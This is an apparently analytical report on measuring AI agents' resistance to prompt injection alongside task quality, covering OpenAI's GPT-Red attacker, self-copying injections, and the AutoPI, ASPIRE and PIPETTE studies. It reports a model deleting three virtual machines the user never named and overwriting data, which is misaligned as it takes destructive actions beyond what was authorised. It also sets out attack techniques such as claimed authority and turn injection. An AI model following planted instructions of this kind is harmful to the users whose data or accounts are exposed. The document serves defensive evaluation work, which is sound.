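| Stronger attacks through search and function calls | 9% |
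| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and unfamiliar tasks and domains | 11% to almost 50% |

The first two tests are too easy to show further progress. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.3 Instant, an earlier model, already resisted 99.8% of the known attacks through connected apps.

OpenAI's researchers made the last test deliberately hard. They measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on kinds of task left out of its injection training, including all agentic coding. Some of the failures may be scoring errors, which OpenAI acknowledges can keep any model from a perfect result. Even so, a developer who saw only the 0.05% figure would not know that some sets of attacks still succeeded almost half the time.

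The gains did not extend to jailbreaks spread over several turns, where GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as its recent predecessors in OpenAI's tests. This fits with GPT-Red's training, which focused less on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images than on text injections. For the travel company, good injection results therefore don't show that a model will refuse a customer who pursues a dishonest request over several turns.

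### Did ordinary users lose anything?

In its announcement of *GPT-Red*, OpenAI recognises that a model can look safer by doing less. It says it tested general capabilities and over-refusal and that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected", but it gives no numbers. The paper also mentions over-refusal tests, but its results and appendices contain no figures for over-refusal or lost capability.

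There are reasons to believe the statement. The defenders in self-play had to finish their tasks, and GPT-5.6 trained on a wide range of ordinary tasks alongside the attacks. The system card also includes a test in which the model must complete a difficult task without overwriting someone else's data:

| Result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrote nothing and solved the task | 44% | 44% |
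| Overwrote nothing but did not solve the task | 44% | 39% |
| Overwrote data | 12% | 17% |

An over-cautious model would leave more tasks safe but unsolved. Sol left fewer and overwrote data more often, which suggests that it had not become over-cautious. However, the test does not measure injection, and OpenAI had stopped using the extra cautionary instructions it gave earlier models.

However, comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 cannot show whether the injection training reduced the model's skill, because a general improvement could hide the loss. OpenAI would need to compare versions of GPT-5.6 trained with and without GPT-Red's attacks.

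Some of the attacks in the paper's appendix show how training a model to resist attacks could make it less useful. In one, the developer's instructions forbid symbols and pictograms, and the user asks for a reply in Chinese. The grader counts Chinese characters as a violation, so the model fails if it replies in Chinese. But a customer who speaks Chinese might send the same message. If a model learns to refuse this request, it will score higher on robustness but serve that customer worse.

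Another attack requests data nested at least 50 levels deep, which is meant to make the model lose count of its brackets and break a formatting rule. A model could become more robust to this attack just by getting better at counting. The direct-injection scores therefore reflect ordinary skill as well as security, and in some cases they also reflect willingness to help.

For indirect injection, the most likely form of over-refusal is ignoring instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. A customer might forward an airline's email and ask the travel agent to carry out the rebooking steps in it. A model trained to distrust instructions in emails might refuse. Pairing such requests with similar emails that contain attacks would test for this, as AgentHarm's benign twins do for refusals of misuse.

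OpenAI's statement also covers only the model. The company reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and that they can hinder legitimate users. It lets those users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Someone doing permitted security work could therefore find the deployed system less useful even if the model itself were just as capable as before.

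Resistance to injection also does not prevent accidents. In one case inside OpenAI, which involved no attacker, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those, possibly losing unsaved work. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to the model's greater persistence. Rewarding a model for resisting attacks and finishing tasks would not discourage this behaviour unless the check on the finished task also covered unrequested changes.

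### What a test by the training attacker can show

GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.6 help check whether training worked. If GPT-5.6 still failed often against the attacker that produced its training examples, OpenAI would know the method needed more work. The results also apply to new environments, so GPT-5.6 cannot simply have memorised the answers.

The environments were new, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could adjust its drafts to GPT-5.6 during a test, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Nasr and colleagues argued that a defence should be tested against an attacker who adapts to it afterwards. Here the defender adapted last, so the 0.05% and 3.77% figures could rise if OpenAI trained GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6.

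GPT-Red normally controls one source per run, whereas a real attacker could plant matching text in an email and on a web page so that each seems to confirm the other. But GPT-Red can query the target and sometimes sees the target's full record, which few outsiders could do. OpenAI also ran these tests without the safeguards that surround the model in its products. The published rates could therefore be too high or too low for a particular deployed agent.

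Results from other attackers are somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks saved from the competition, and it did much better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a set of attacks collected from players of an online game. But both sets are fixed and predate GPT-5.6, so they don't show how well people would do if they could adapt their attacks to it. TechRepublic noted in August 2026 that independent tests were still needed to show how well the results carry over to other applications.

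Damianakis and Psounis showed with Claude Haiku 5.5 that such tests are practical. If a GPT model resisted outside attackers as well as Haiku did, that would be stronger evidence of robustness than an even lower attack success rate against GPT-Red, provided the testers stated their budget and first showed that their attacker could break other models.

### Later models and attacks that spread

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists prompt injection better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless requests. The refusal result covers only requests from users, so it doesn't show whether the agent ignores legitimate instructions in an email.

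In October, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to OpenAI figures reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. That leaves failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect injection remains the harder problem. If OpenAI used the same tests as for GPT-5.6 Sol, direct failures fell by about four-fifths and indirect failures by only about a quarter.

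In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had discovered prompt injections that copy themselves, much like a computer worm. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that hijacked agents copied the injection into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. A success rate does not fully capture the danger of this kind of attack. The copying happened only in simulation, and OpenAI saw no effect outside it.

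In an attack like this, the number of other agents that each hijacked agent can reach matters as much as the success rate. If each copy had a 3.77% chance of hijacking the agent that read it, the attack would tend to die out unless each hijacked agent reached at least 27 others. OpenAI plans to train future models against self-copying injections, which would lower the chance that each copy works. Outside commentators recommend that companies also restrict which agents can write files or send messages, which would reduce the number of others each hijacked agent can reach.

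## Three studies of what the attack success rate leaves out

GPT-Red's success rates show how often attacks succeeded, but not how many different methods worked. If 40 of 100 attacks on the travel company's agent succeed, all 40 might use the same trick or each might use a different one. The attack success rate is 40% either way, but one fix might stop all 40 attacks in the first case and would stop few in the second. Three studies from October and November 2026, AutoPI, ASPIRE and PIPETTE, looked at how varied successful attacks are and why that matters to a developer.

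### One weak class is enough

An attacker needs only one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis, who built AutoPI, therefore argue that an agent is no more robust than its resistance to the worst class of attack. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the agent withstands the best available attacker when that attacker may use only techniques from class c. If a test includes only some classes, S, out of the full set C, then

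lowest R_c among the classes in S ≥ lowest R_c among the classes in C

Leaving out attack classes can overstate the agent's robustness but never understate it. If the travel agent withstands each of five classes in 95% of scenarios and a sixth in 40%, a test that omits the sixth will give a score of 95%.

Even the result for the worst attack class can overstate the agent's robustness. Suppose two classes each break 40% of scenarios, with no overlap. The agent withstands each class alone in 60% of scenarios, but it withstands an attacker who can use both in only 20%.

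Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, show that a general search can miss a weakness it could have found. The model withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. It withstood only 36% when the attacker was limited to turn injection, which makes planted text look like a new turn in the conversation. An ideal attacker free to choose any technique would do at least as well as the limited one, because it could also choose turn injection, so the general search must have used turn injection too little or too badly.

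*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions and concludes that the number of attacks alone does not establish how broad a test is. A test with a thousand attacks of one kind can still omit the kind the agent is most vulnerable to.

### AutoPI works through a list of techniques

AutoPI's search follows PIAtlas, an earlier taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis. PIAtlas has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Each class keeps the attacker's goal the same and changes one aspect of the planted text: how strongly it reads as an instruction, where it seems to come from, how legible it is, what reason it gives for complying, what situation it describes, or what form of response it demands.

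In each AgentDojo scenario, AutoPI first tries the benchmark's urgent-note template. An attacker model then writes one injection for every sub-technique. If none works, a judge diagnoses the failures and the attacker model writes up to three new variants of each, for a maximum of 529 attempts. AutoPI stops at the first success. A second strategy skips the taxonomy and just rewrites the urgent note repeatedly.

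Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with two attackers that learn before the test begins. One is PIMiner, from *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which keeps a written library of attack strategies. For each scenario, one model picks the most relevant strategies and another uses them to write and revise an attack. After a batch of scenarios, a third model updates the library. It can respond to a success by adding an example to an existing strategy, widening that strategy's scope or creating a new strategy, and it narrows a strategy's scope after repeated failures. PIMiner can then use the library against a model it has not attacked before.

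Climbing the Hill, the other trained attacker, is a small language model. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train it against increasingly robust targets.

One attempt by PIMiner uses about as much computation as 24 attempts by AutoPI, so comparing them over an equal number of attempts would be unfair. Damianakis and Psounis therefore gave each attacker the same amount of computation as AutoPI's full sweep, including any training. The table shows the results on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B.

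| Attacker | Trained beforehand | Attempts per scenario (k) | ASR@k | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed urgent-note template | No | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | Yes | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | No | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | No | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |

The technique counts come from longer runs, in which PIMiner and Climbing the Hill had up to 100 attempts per scenario. The extra attempts could only raise their counts, so they do not bias the comparison in AutoPI's favour.

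Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's full sweep, but used ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the agent was obliged to act. PIMiner's library also became concentrated, with two of its seven strategies supplying about 80% of the examples shown to its attacker model.

A developer looking for weaknesses to fix learns more from AutoPI's 31 techniques than from Climbing the Hill's higher success rate. But a developer who ran only the full sweep would conclude that the agent withstood attack in 57% of scenarios, when Climbing the Hill broke all but 16%. Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of scenarios on its first attempt, almost as many as the full sweep broke in 529 attempts.

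The trade-off also appears within AutoPI. With 529 attempts each, rewriting the template broke 67.0% of scenarios and the full sweep broke 42.9%. Rewriting works well when the starting template is good, because small changes can turn a near miss into a success. But almost all of the successful rewrites kept one of the template's original techniques, and no new technique appeared after the hundredth attempt.

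AutoPI's coverage measure counts a technique only if an attack using it succeeds, so it does not show how much of the taxonomy the test tried. This matters most for a robust agent, which will have low coverage even if the attacker has tried every technique in the taxonomy. A developer also needs the number of techniques tried to distinguish a technique that failed from one that nobody tested.

### What the low rates on Claude Haiku 5.5 can show

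All the attackers did badly against Claude Haiku 5.5. The fixed template broke 4 of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke 5 each, and AutoPI's full sweep broke 6. Damianakis and Psounis describe AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than those of the other adaptive attackers. The 20% is the difference between 6 scenarios and 5, and the 50% is the difference between 6 and AutoDojo's 4 on the 57 scenarios AutoDojo supports. These results are good evidence that Haiku resists this kind of attack, but they can't show which attacker is best.

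AutoPI's six successes covered five of the six classes, compared with four for Climbing the Hill and two for PIMiner. Haiku's remaining weaknesses therefore do not seem to come from a single kind of injection that Anthropic could train against, although six successes are too few to show how common each kind is.

Wang and colleagues had reported a much higher success rate for PIMiner against an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. PIMiner succeeded in 40.0% of 30 AgentDojo scenarios when limited to about ten attempts. The newer model is probably much more robust, but the attacks also differed. Damianakis and Psounis ran PIMiner and AutoPI with Qwen3.6-35B, while Wang and colleagues had built PIMiner around stronger models.

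A stronger attacker might therefore find more. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of attacking agents share notes and their best attempts. Each team started from a different strategy, which gives the search some of the breadth that AutoPI gets from its taxonomy. Every target became significantly less resistant as the attackers became more capable. The targets were Gemini and open-weight models, so the size of the effect on Haiku is unknown.

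Kurakin and colleagues also changed what counts as a successful attack. Most benchmarks give the attacker a malicious goal, so an agent may follow the planted text and stop only when it recognises that the action is harmful. The attack success rate counts this as resistance. In their 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal was usually a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording health data after the user had booked a tutoring session. An agent that makes this call has followed the attacker's instruction, regardless of what it knows about security.

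### Who chose the list?

AutoPI uses the PIAtlas taxonomy to write its attacks and is then scored on techniques listed in PIAtlas. The two researchers who built AutoPI also wrote the taxonomy. A high score could therefore simply mean that AutoPI and its measure classify attacks in the same way.

Damianakis and Psounis checked for this in three ways. First, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label the techniques in each attacker's successful texts. It worked from the text alone, without knowing which attacker wrote it or which technique the attacker meant to use. Three separate calls labelled each text, and a technique normally counted if two of them found it. This prevents AutoPI from getting credit for techniques it intended to use but didn't.

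The next comparison used equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's full sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner fell from nine techniques in the full results to 2.5. Many of its extra techniques must work rarely, since they tend to drop out of a smaller sample. They may still matter to a defender, but they are not all equally large vulnerabilities.

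In the third check, which used no taxonomy, Damianakis and Psounis converted the text of each attack into a numerical representation and measured how far apart the representations were. AutoPI's attacks were the most varied in the scenarios that the fixed template could not break, but across all scenarios PIMiner matched AutoPI's variety with one conversion method and exceeded it with the other. AutoPI always tries the fixed template first, so about a quarter of its successes are that template, which reduces its variety.

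The labels also record which techniques appear in a successful injection but not which of them made it work, and none of these checks fixes that. A typical successful injection by Climbing the Hill is 219 words long, compared with 31 for the injections from AutoPI's sweep, and long texts can include techniques that contribute nothing. This probably explains the opposite result on the IPI Arena scenarios, where no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes. At an equal sample size, PIMiner showed 16.9 techniques there and AutoPI showed 8.8, because each of PIMiner's injections combined about five.

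The checks make it credible that AutoPI finds a wider range of attacks on AgentDojo, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. AutoPI covered 31 of the 34 listed techniques, which doesn't mean it found 91% of the ways to attack an agent, because the list can grow and describes only how the attacker constructs the text. AgentDojo sets where the text appears and what the attacker wants.

### ASPIRE maps where attacks can lead

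*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose those two things as well. Its unit of coverage is a combination of the harmful consequence, the method of injection, and the environment where the agent reads the planted text. For the travel company, an unauthorised refund caused by a fake payment notice in a hotel review is one combination. Putting the same notice in an email would create a second, and so would using the same hotel review to make the agent leak a passport number. Rewording the notice would not create a new combination.

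ASPIRE starts by reading the descriptions of the agent's tools to work out where outsiders could place text, which tools would read it, and which tools could then do damage. It then maps the possible paths from the source of the text, through the agent's planning, to an action. As tests run, it marks each step as supported, blocked, conditional, exhausted or untested.

In one example, planted text in a calendar reached the agent in all four tests and led it to send an email in two of them. A confirmation check blocked another path, and ASPIRE had not yet tested the path to the agent's memory. An attack success rate of 50% would have described the emails but omitted the memory path. The map records where each failed attempt stopped, and He and colleagues do not treat these failures as proof of security.

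Two language-model roles use the map to choose what to test. One explores paths with little or no evidence. The other exploits promising results by repeating them, repairing attacks that nearly worked and trying them in new places. The table shows what each role achieved on AgentDojo's simulated workplaces with an agent based on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Search | ASR per attempt | Unique vulnerabilities |
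|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

When each role was used alone, exploiting known leads had the higher success rate, but exploring found more than three times as many vulnerabilities. A team choosing red-teaming software by success rate would have picked the narrower search. The two roles together did better on both measures than either did alone, so a broad search does not have to lower the success rate if the attacker also follows up on what it finds.

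ASPIRE's 52.4% success rate is not directly comparable with that of the older attackers in the same study, which succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests. The older attackers had to work with fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE wrote its own user requests and chose its own harmful consequences, so it could concentrate on situations in which the agent was weak. This helps it find faults, but it makes the success rate a poor estimate of the danger in any given situation.

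Counting vulnerabilities can also change which defence looks best. He et al. tested three defences on the same agent: Spotlighting and MELON, both described in the AgentDojo section, and PI-Guard, a trained detector. Damianakis and Psounis report what share of the unique vulnerabilities each defence removed.

| Defence | ASR per attempt | Fall in ASR | Unique vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|---|
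| None | 52.4% | – | – |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 6.5 points | 7.3% |
| MELON | 51.0% | 1.4 points | 18.8% |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 10.4 points | 12.5% |

MELON barely changed the attack success rate but removed the most vulnerabilities. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because ASPIRE generates new tests in each run and the counts are small (18.8% of 96 is 18 vulnerabilities). None of the defences reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

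The three-part unit also shows when attacks keep causing the same few kinds of harm, which a list of techniques would miss. When a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ran the attacks, two randomly chosen vulnerabilities had different injection methods 66% of the time, about the same as with Gemini 3.7 Flash. But they had different consequences only 48% of the time, compared with 74% for the larger model.

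### More training attacks, weaker defence

Repetition also matters after the test, because developers train agents on the attacks that succeeded. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at KTH in Stockholm and the universities of Waterloo and Zhejiang. They used two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to collect attacks on the small model Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that were in neither collection.

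| Attacker that supplied the training attacks | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks collected | Highest hijacking rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

PISmith's attacks succeeded on twice as many tasks and produced far more training material, but the agent trained on it was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. An attacker that finds a working trick tends to reuse it across tasks, so the agent trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks and remains vulnerable to others.

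The test used only 40 tasks, so a gap of eight or more would appear about one time in ten even if the two copies were equally robust. The researchers found the same pattern in three of the four setups they tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained model, so 47.5% is not an estimate of how often the agent would be hijacked in ordinary use.

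The two collections also came from different attackers, so they may have differed in more than size and variety. A cleaner experiment would train on equal numbers of attacks from the same attacker and vary only how many techniques they used. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result that comes closer to this. Adding machine-generated attacks to an agent's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. The added attacks clustered around two templates.

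They also cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text the user pasted. A test limited to tool results would have shown only the improvement.

PISmith and RL-Hammer both try to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, reports that attackers learn to earn rewards for variety without becoming more varied in substance. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer did so by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured the loss of diversity directly in three training runs. By the end, the attacks were less diverse than those of the untrained attacker for 22 to 24 of 25 target behaviours. Yet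 17% to 34% of the attacks in training still succeeded, so a developer watching only the success rate would have had no reason to stop.

In response, the Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers built PIPETTE, which sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique new to it. Google takes a similar approach with Gemini 4, rewarding its automated red teamer for new techniques but not for new wordings. OpenAI used several defenders to keep GPT-Red's attacks varied.

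PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Because PIPETTE combines varied attacks with the new check, these low rates cannot show how much the variety contributed on its own.

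The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, up from 61.86% before training. These percentages match 63 and 60 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, so the improvement is probably only three tasks. That is too small to show that training made the agent more useful, but it is evidence against the worry that the agent became safer by giving up more often.

### Quality averages can hide failures in the same way

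A quality score also depends on which tasks the tester includes. Suppose the travel company tests its agent on 80 requests to change a date and 20 to cancel a booking paid for with two cards. The agent completes 76 of the date changes and 8 of the cancellations, for a score of 84%. If the company adds another 100 date changes and the agent completes 95, the score rises to 89.5%, even though the agent has not improved and still fails most of the cancellations.

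The customer-service agents in Im's study made forbidden database changes far more often in airline runs than in retail runs. A company that tested only the retail tasks would have seen almost no problem, however many it ran.

The remedy in both kinds of test is to report results by category and list the untested categories. Quality evaluators could adapt ASPIRE's map by replacing consequence, method and environment with the type of request, the tool and the customer's situation. The travel company might then notice that it had tested cancellations and split payments separately but never together.

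The two kinds of test should combine their categories differently. If one customer in five really does ask to cancel a booking paid for with two cards, 84% is a fair estimate of the share of customers the agent serves well. But an attacker, unlike a customer, can choose a technique because the agent handles it badly, so how often a technique appears in a test, or even in past attacks, is a poor guide to how much weight it deserves.

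Some failures belong in both the security and the quality results. Kurakin and colleagues point out that calling an unrelated tool is poor instruction-following even when the call is harmless. If the travel agent adds an unrequested seat preference because of an instruction in a hotel review, a quality team may see a minor error that costs nothing. A security team should see an agent that follows instructions in hotel reviews, and should test whether a review can also make it call the refund tool.

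## How the two sets of results are combined in a release decision

After testing its booking agent, the travel company has quality scores, refusal rates and several attack success rates, and must decide whether to release the new version. None of the seven cases settles that decision. The table shows how far each one combines the two kinds of result.

| Case | Who is hostile | What is scored | How success is checked | Quality measure alongside | How the two are joined |
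|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Simulated user, or planted content | Share of attacks that break the policy | Judges, plus pattern matching for leaks | Coherence, groundedness, tool-call accuracy | Separate scores; the customer decides |
| AgentHarm | The user | Refusals and harm score | Program code, with narrow questions for a judge | The same measures on benign twins | Side by side |
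| AgentDojo | An outsider who plants text | Targeted ASR | Program code | Benign utility, utility under attack | Both checked in the same run |
| τ-bench and τ-break | Nobody in τ-bench, the customer in τ-break | Task success, forbidden actions | Program code | τ-bench's success rate and pass^k | Separate tests on shared tasks |
| IPI Arena | Human contestants who plant text | ASR per attempt, scenarios broken | Program code, plus a judge of concealment | None on the same tasks | Correlation with a science test |
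| GPT-Red | A trained attacker | ASR per attempt or per scenario | Program code and judges | Whether the defender finished its task | In the training reward |
| AutoPI, ASPIRE, PIPETTE | Automated attackers that plant text | ASR and variety of successful attacks | AgentDojo's programs for AutoPI | Benign utility, for some defences | Separate figures |

AgentDojo and GPT-Red's training are the only cases where a single run tests both whether the agent served the user and whether it resisted the attack. In the other cases, a team has to combine percentages from different runs, and sometimes from different tasks.

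### Five ways of joining the results

Suppose version X of an agent completes 92% of ordinary tasks and withstands 80% of attacks, while version Y completes 80% and withstands 92%.

The simplest approach is to report both figures and let whoever approves the release weigh them. Strands Agents presents its two kinds of test this way, and points out that an agent can score high on quality and still have no defense against a jailbreak. Reporting the figures separately loses no information, but without a set standard, a team under pressure to launch can decide after seeing the results that the weaker figure matters less.

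Minimum thresholds prevent this if the team sets them before testing. With minimums of 75% for completed tasks and 90% for attacks withstood, Y passes and X fails, however many tasks X completes. However, a 90% threshold fails an agent at 89.9% and passes one at 90.1%, even though the two rates are nearly the same. An agent whose true rate equals the threshold will pass about half the time by luck, so the team should apply the threshold to a confidence bound instead of the measured rate.

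A team can also give credit only when the agent completes a task safely, as completion under policy and AgentDojo's utility under attack do. This requires recording both completion and safety for each run. Even if X's two percentages came from the same attacked runs, the share of runs that were both complete and safe could be anywhere from 72% to 80%, and the same is true of Y.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) uses the same kind of record to calculate separate attack success rates for runs in which the agent completed the user's task and runs in which it did not. This isolates the hijacks that a user is least likely to notice, those in which the agent still completes the task.

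Plotting utility against ASR compares many versions at once. A version that is both less useful and easier to attack than another can be dropped, however the two measures are weighted. X and Y would both stay on the plot, since each is better on one axis. The comparison is fair only if every version faced an attacker with the same budget. The plot can also show how weakly utility and ASR are related. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and surrounding software, and utility ranged only from 75.0% to 97.6%, while ASR ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%.

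The last method is a weighted average. With equal weights, X scores (0.92 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.86 and Y scores (0.80 + 0.92) ÷ 2 = 0.86, even though attacks succeed against X two and a half times as often as against Y. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because the choice of weight alone then decides how these two versions rank. Y ranks first if safety gets more than half the weight, and X ranks first if it gets less. Multiplying the scores also produces a tie, since both products are 0.736.

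### Is a single score ever worth having?

There is a good argument for combining quality and security results into a single score. Somebody has to weigh one against the other before a release anyway, and publishing the weights lets others criticize that judgment. A single score also lets software compare hundreds of versions overnight. It can also correct for a misleading attack success rate (ASR), since an agent that does nothing has a perfect ASR of zero. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) gives this last reason for reporting net resilient performance, a joint measure of task performance under attack and resistance to attack.

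Combining task completion and attack success into a single score requires a weight between them, which the tests don't supply. A one-point rise in task completion means that one more customer in 100 gets what they wanted, while a one-point rise in attack success means that one more attack in 100 works. Whether these balance out depends on how many attacks there are and how much harm each successful one does. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue more generally that aggregate scores and one-off success criteria increasingly obscure how agents behave. A single score is useful for ranking versions that have already met a separate minimum on each measure, but it is a poor basis for approving a version for release.

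Severity weighting tries to supply the exchange rate by adding up the expected loss over all types of attack:

expected loss = sum of (number of attackers × ASR × average loss per success)

This stops a leaked set of instructions from counting as much as a stolen passport number. But the number of attackers has to be estimated from outside the test, as Microsoft's warning about its missing "observational population" implies. That number also changes after release, since attackers who find a weakness will use it again and tell others. The travel company's figures below show how much can depend on this estimate.

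### What a clean result proves

Suppose 300 independent attacks on the agent all fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

If no attacks succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attacks. Zero successes in 300 attacks is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to almost 1%. At 1% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

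The 1% upper bound requires 300 independent attacks. If the tester wrote 30 scenarios and tried ten rewordings of each, and all the rewordings of a scenario succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent results and the upper bound rises to about 9.5%. Either bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, so a stronger attacker could succeed more often.

Real attempts aren't independent either, so the 63% could be too high or too low. The 1% average could come from one scenario in 100 where the attack always succeeds and 99 where it never does. A person who made 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would then have only a 1% chance of succeeding at all. But a person who learns from each refusal may have a much better chance than 63%. The company can also reduce the chance of success by blocking an account after several suspicious messages.

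Testers can allow for unequal difficulty with a statistical model that estimates it. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, applied generalised linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The benchmarks were ordinary question sets, so the same benefit has yet to be shown for attacks that change in response to the agent.

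### Correcting for the judge's errors

The figures so far assume that the tester knows which attacks succeeded. Suppose instead that a judge reports a 6% success rate. Human labels show that it recognises 90% of real successes (its sensitivity) and wrongly reports 3% of failed attacks as successes (its false-positive rate). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

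true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The estimated real success rate is (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or about 3.4%. In 1,000 attacks, there would be about 34 real successes. The judge would detect 31 of them and wrongly count 29 failed attacks as successes, giving the 60 it reported.

The correction depends on how well the tester knows the judge's error rates. Suppose the 6% comes from 1,000 attacks and the error rates come from human labels on 100 successful and 100 failed attacks. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to about 7% for the true rate. If people label 1,000 failed attacks instead of 100, the interval narrows to about 1.5% to 5.7%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling more cases where doing so reduces the uncertainty most, which here means checking failed attacks for false alarms.

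This judge overstates the success rate when the true rate is below about 23% and understates it when the true rate is higher. For example, a true rate of 50% would appear as 46.5%. Differences between versions therefore look smaller than they are, even when the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both.

Judges may make different kinds of mistakes on red-teaming results than on quality results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 outputs from attacks on chat models. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. Combining several judges' verdicts didn't fix this, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong one.

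The study probably makes judges look worse than they would in a complete test, because its labellers only read outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The judges and target models are also fairly old. However, attack success rates are calculated from flagged outputs, so the warning still applies to those rates. In one comparison, an attack that samples many responses had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction, because each extra response gave the judge another chance to wrongly flag one as harmful.

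*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that errors also depend on the kind of judge. A classifier trained for the job flagged too many responses, while general language models missed too many. A sentence of refusal placed before harmful content could mislead some of the language models. The paper suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. In the example above, this would give 3.1% instead of 3.4%, because it removes the false successes but doesn't add back the missed ones.

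Lee and colleagues' formula stays valid even if the share of successes differs between the human-labelled sample and the test, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to doubt that they will be the same. The travel company should therefore label a fresh sample from its own agent after any large change to the agent or the attacker, and should not use error rates from a paper about chatbots.

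The same arithmetic applies to quality judges, which may instead pass too many bad runs, as in Im's study of customer-service agents. If a judge passes 95% of good runs and 85% of bad ones, the correction divides by the difference, 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed score becomes ten points in the corrected score. No practical amount of labelling makes the result useful.

Giving the judge more of the record can help, but it involves trade-offs. *ActBench* (2026), a safety test for agents that work on a user's computer, found that evidence from the agent's actions and files matched what had happened better than text alone did. Depending on which of these records the evaluator used, however, it either became more precise but missed more cases, or caught more cases but became less precise.

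### The software around the model

All results have to come from the same build, meaning one fixed version of the deployed agent. If the company measures quality with its content filter off and security with the filter on, the two figures describe different configurations, and a customer using the agent gets only one of them.

Evidence from 2026 shows that the harness around the model can affect both sets of results. In *HarnessRisk*, configuration was the most vulnerable stage in all three harnesses. At this stage, an attack can change a security setting during work the user has authorised. Some combinations of model and harness detected the danger in more than 90% of runs, but many attacks on them succeeded.

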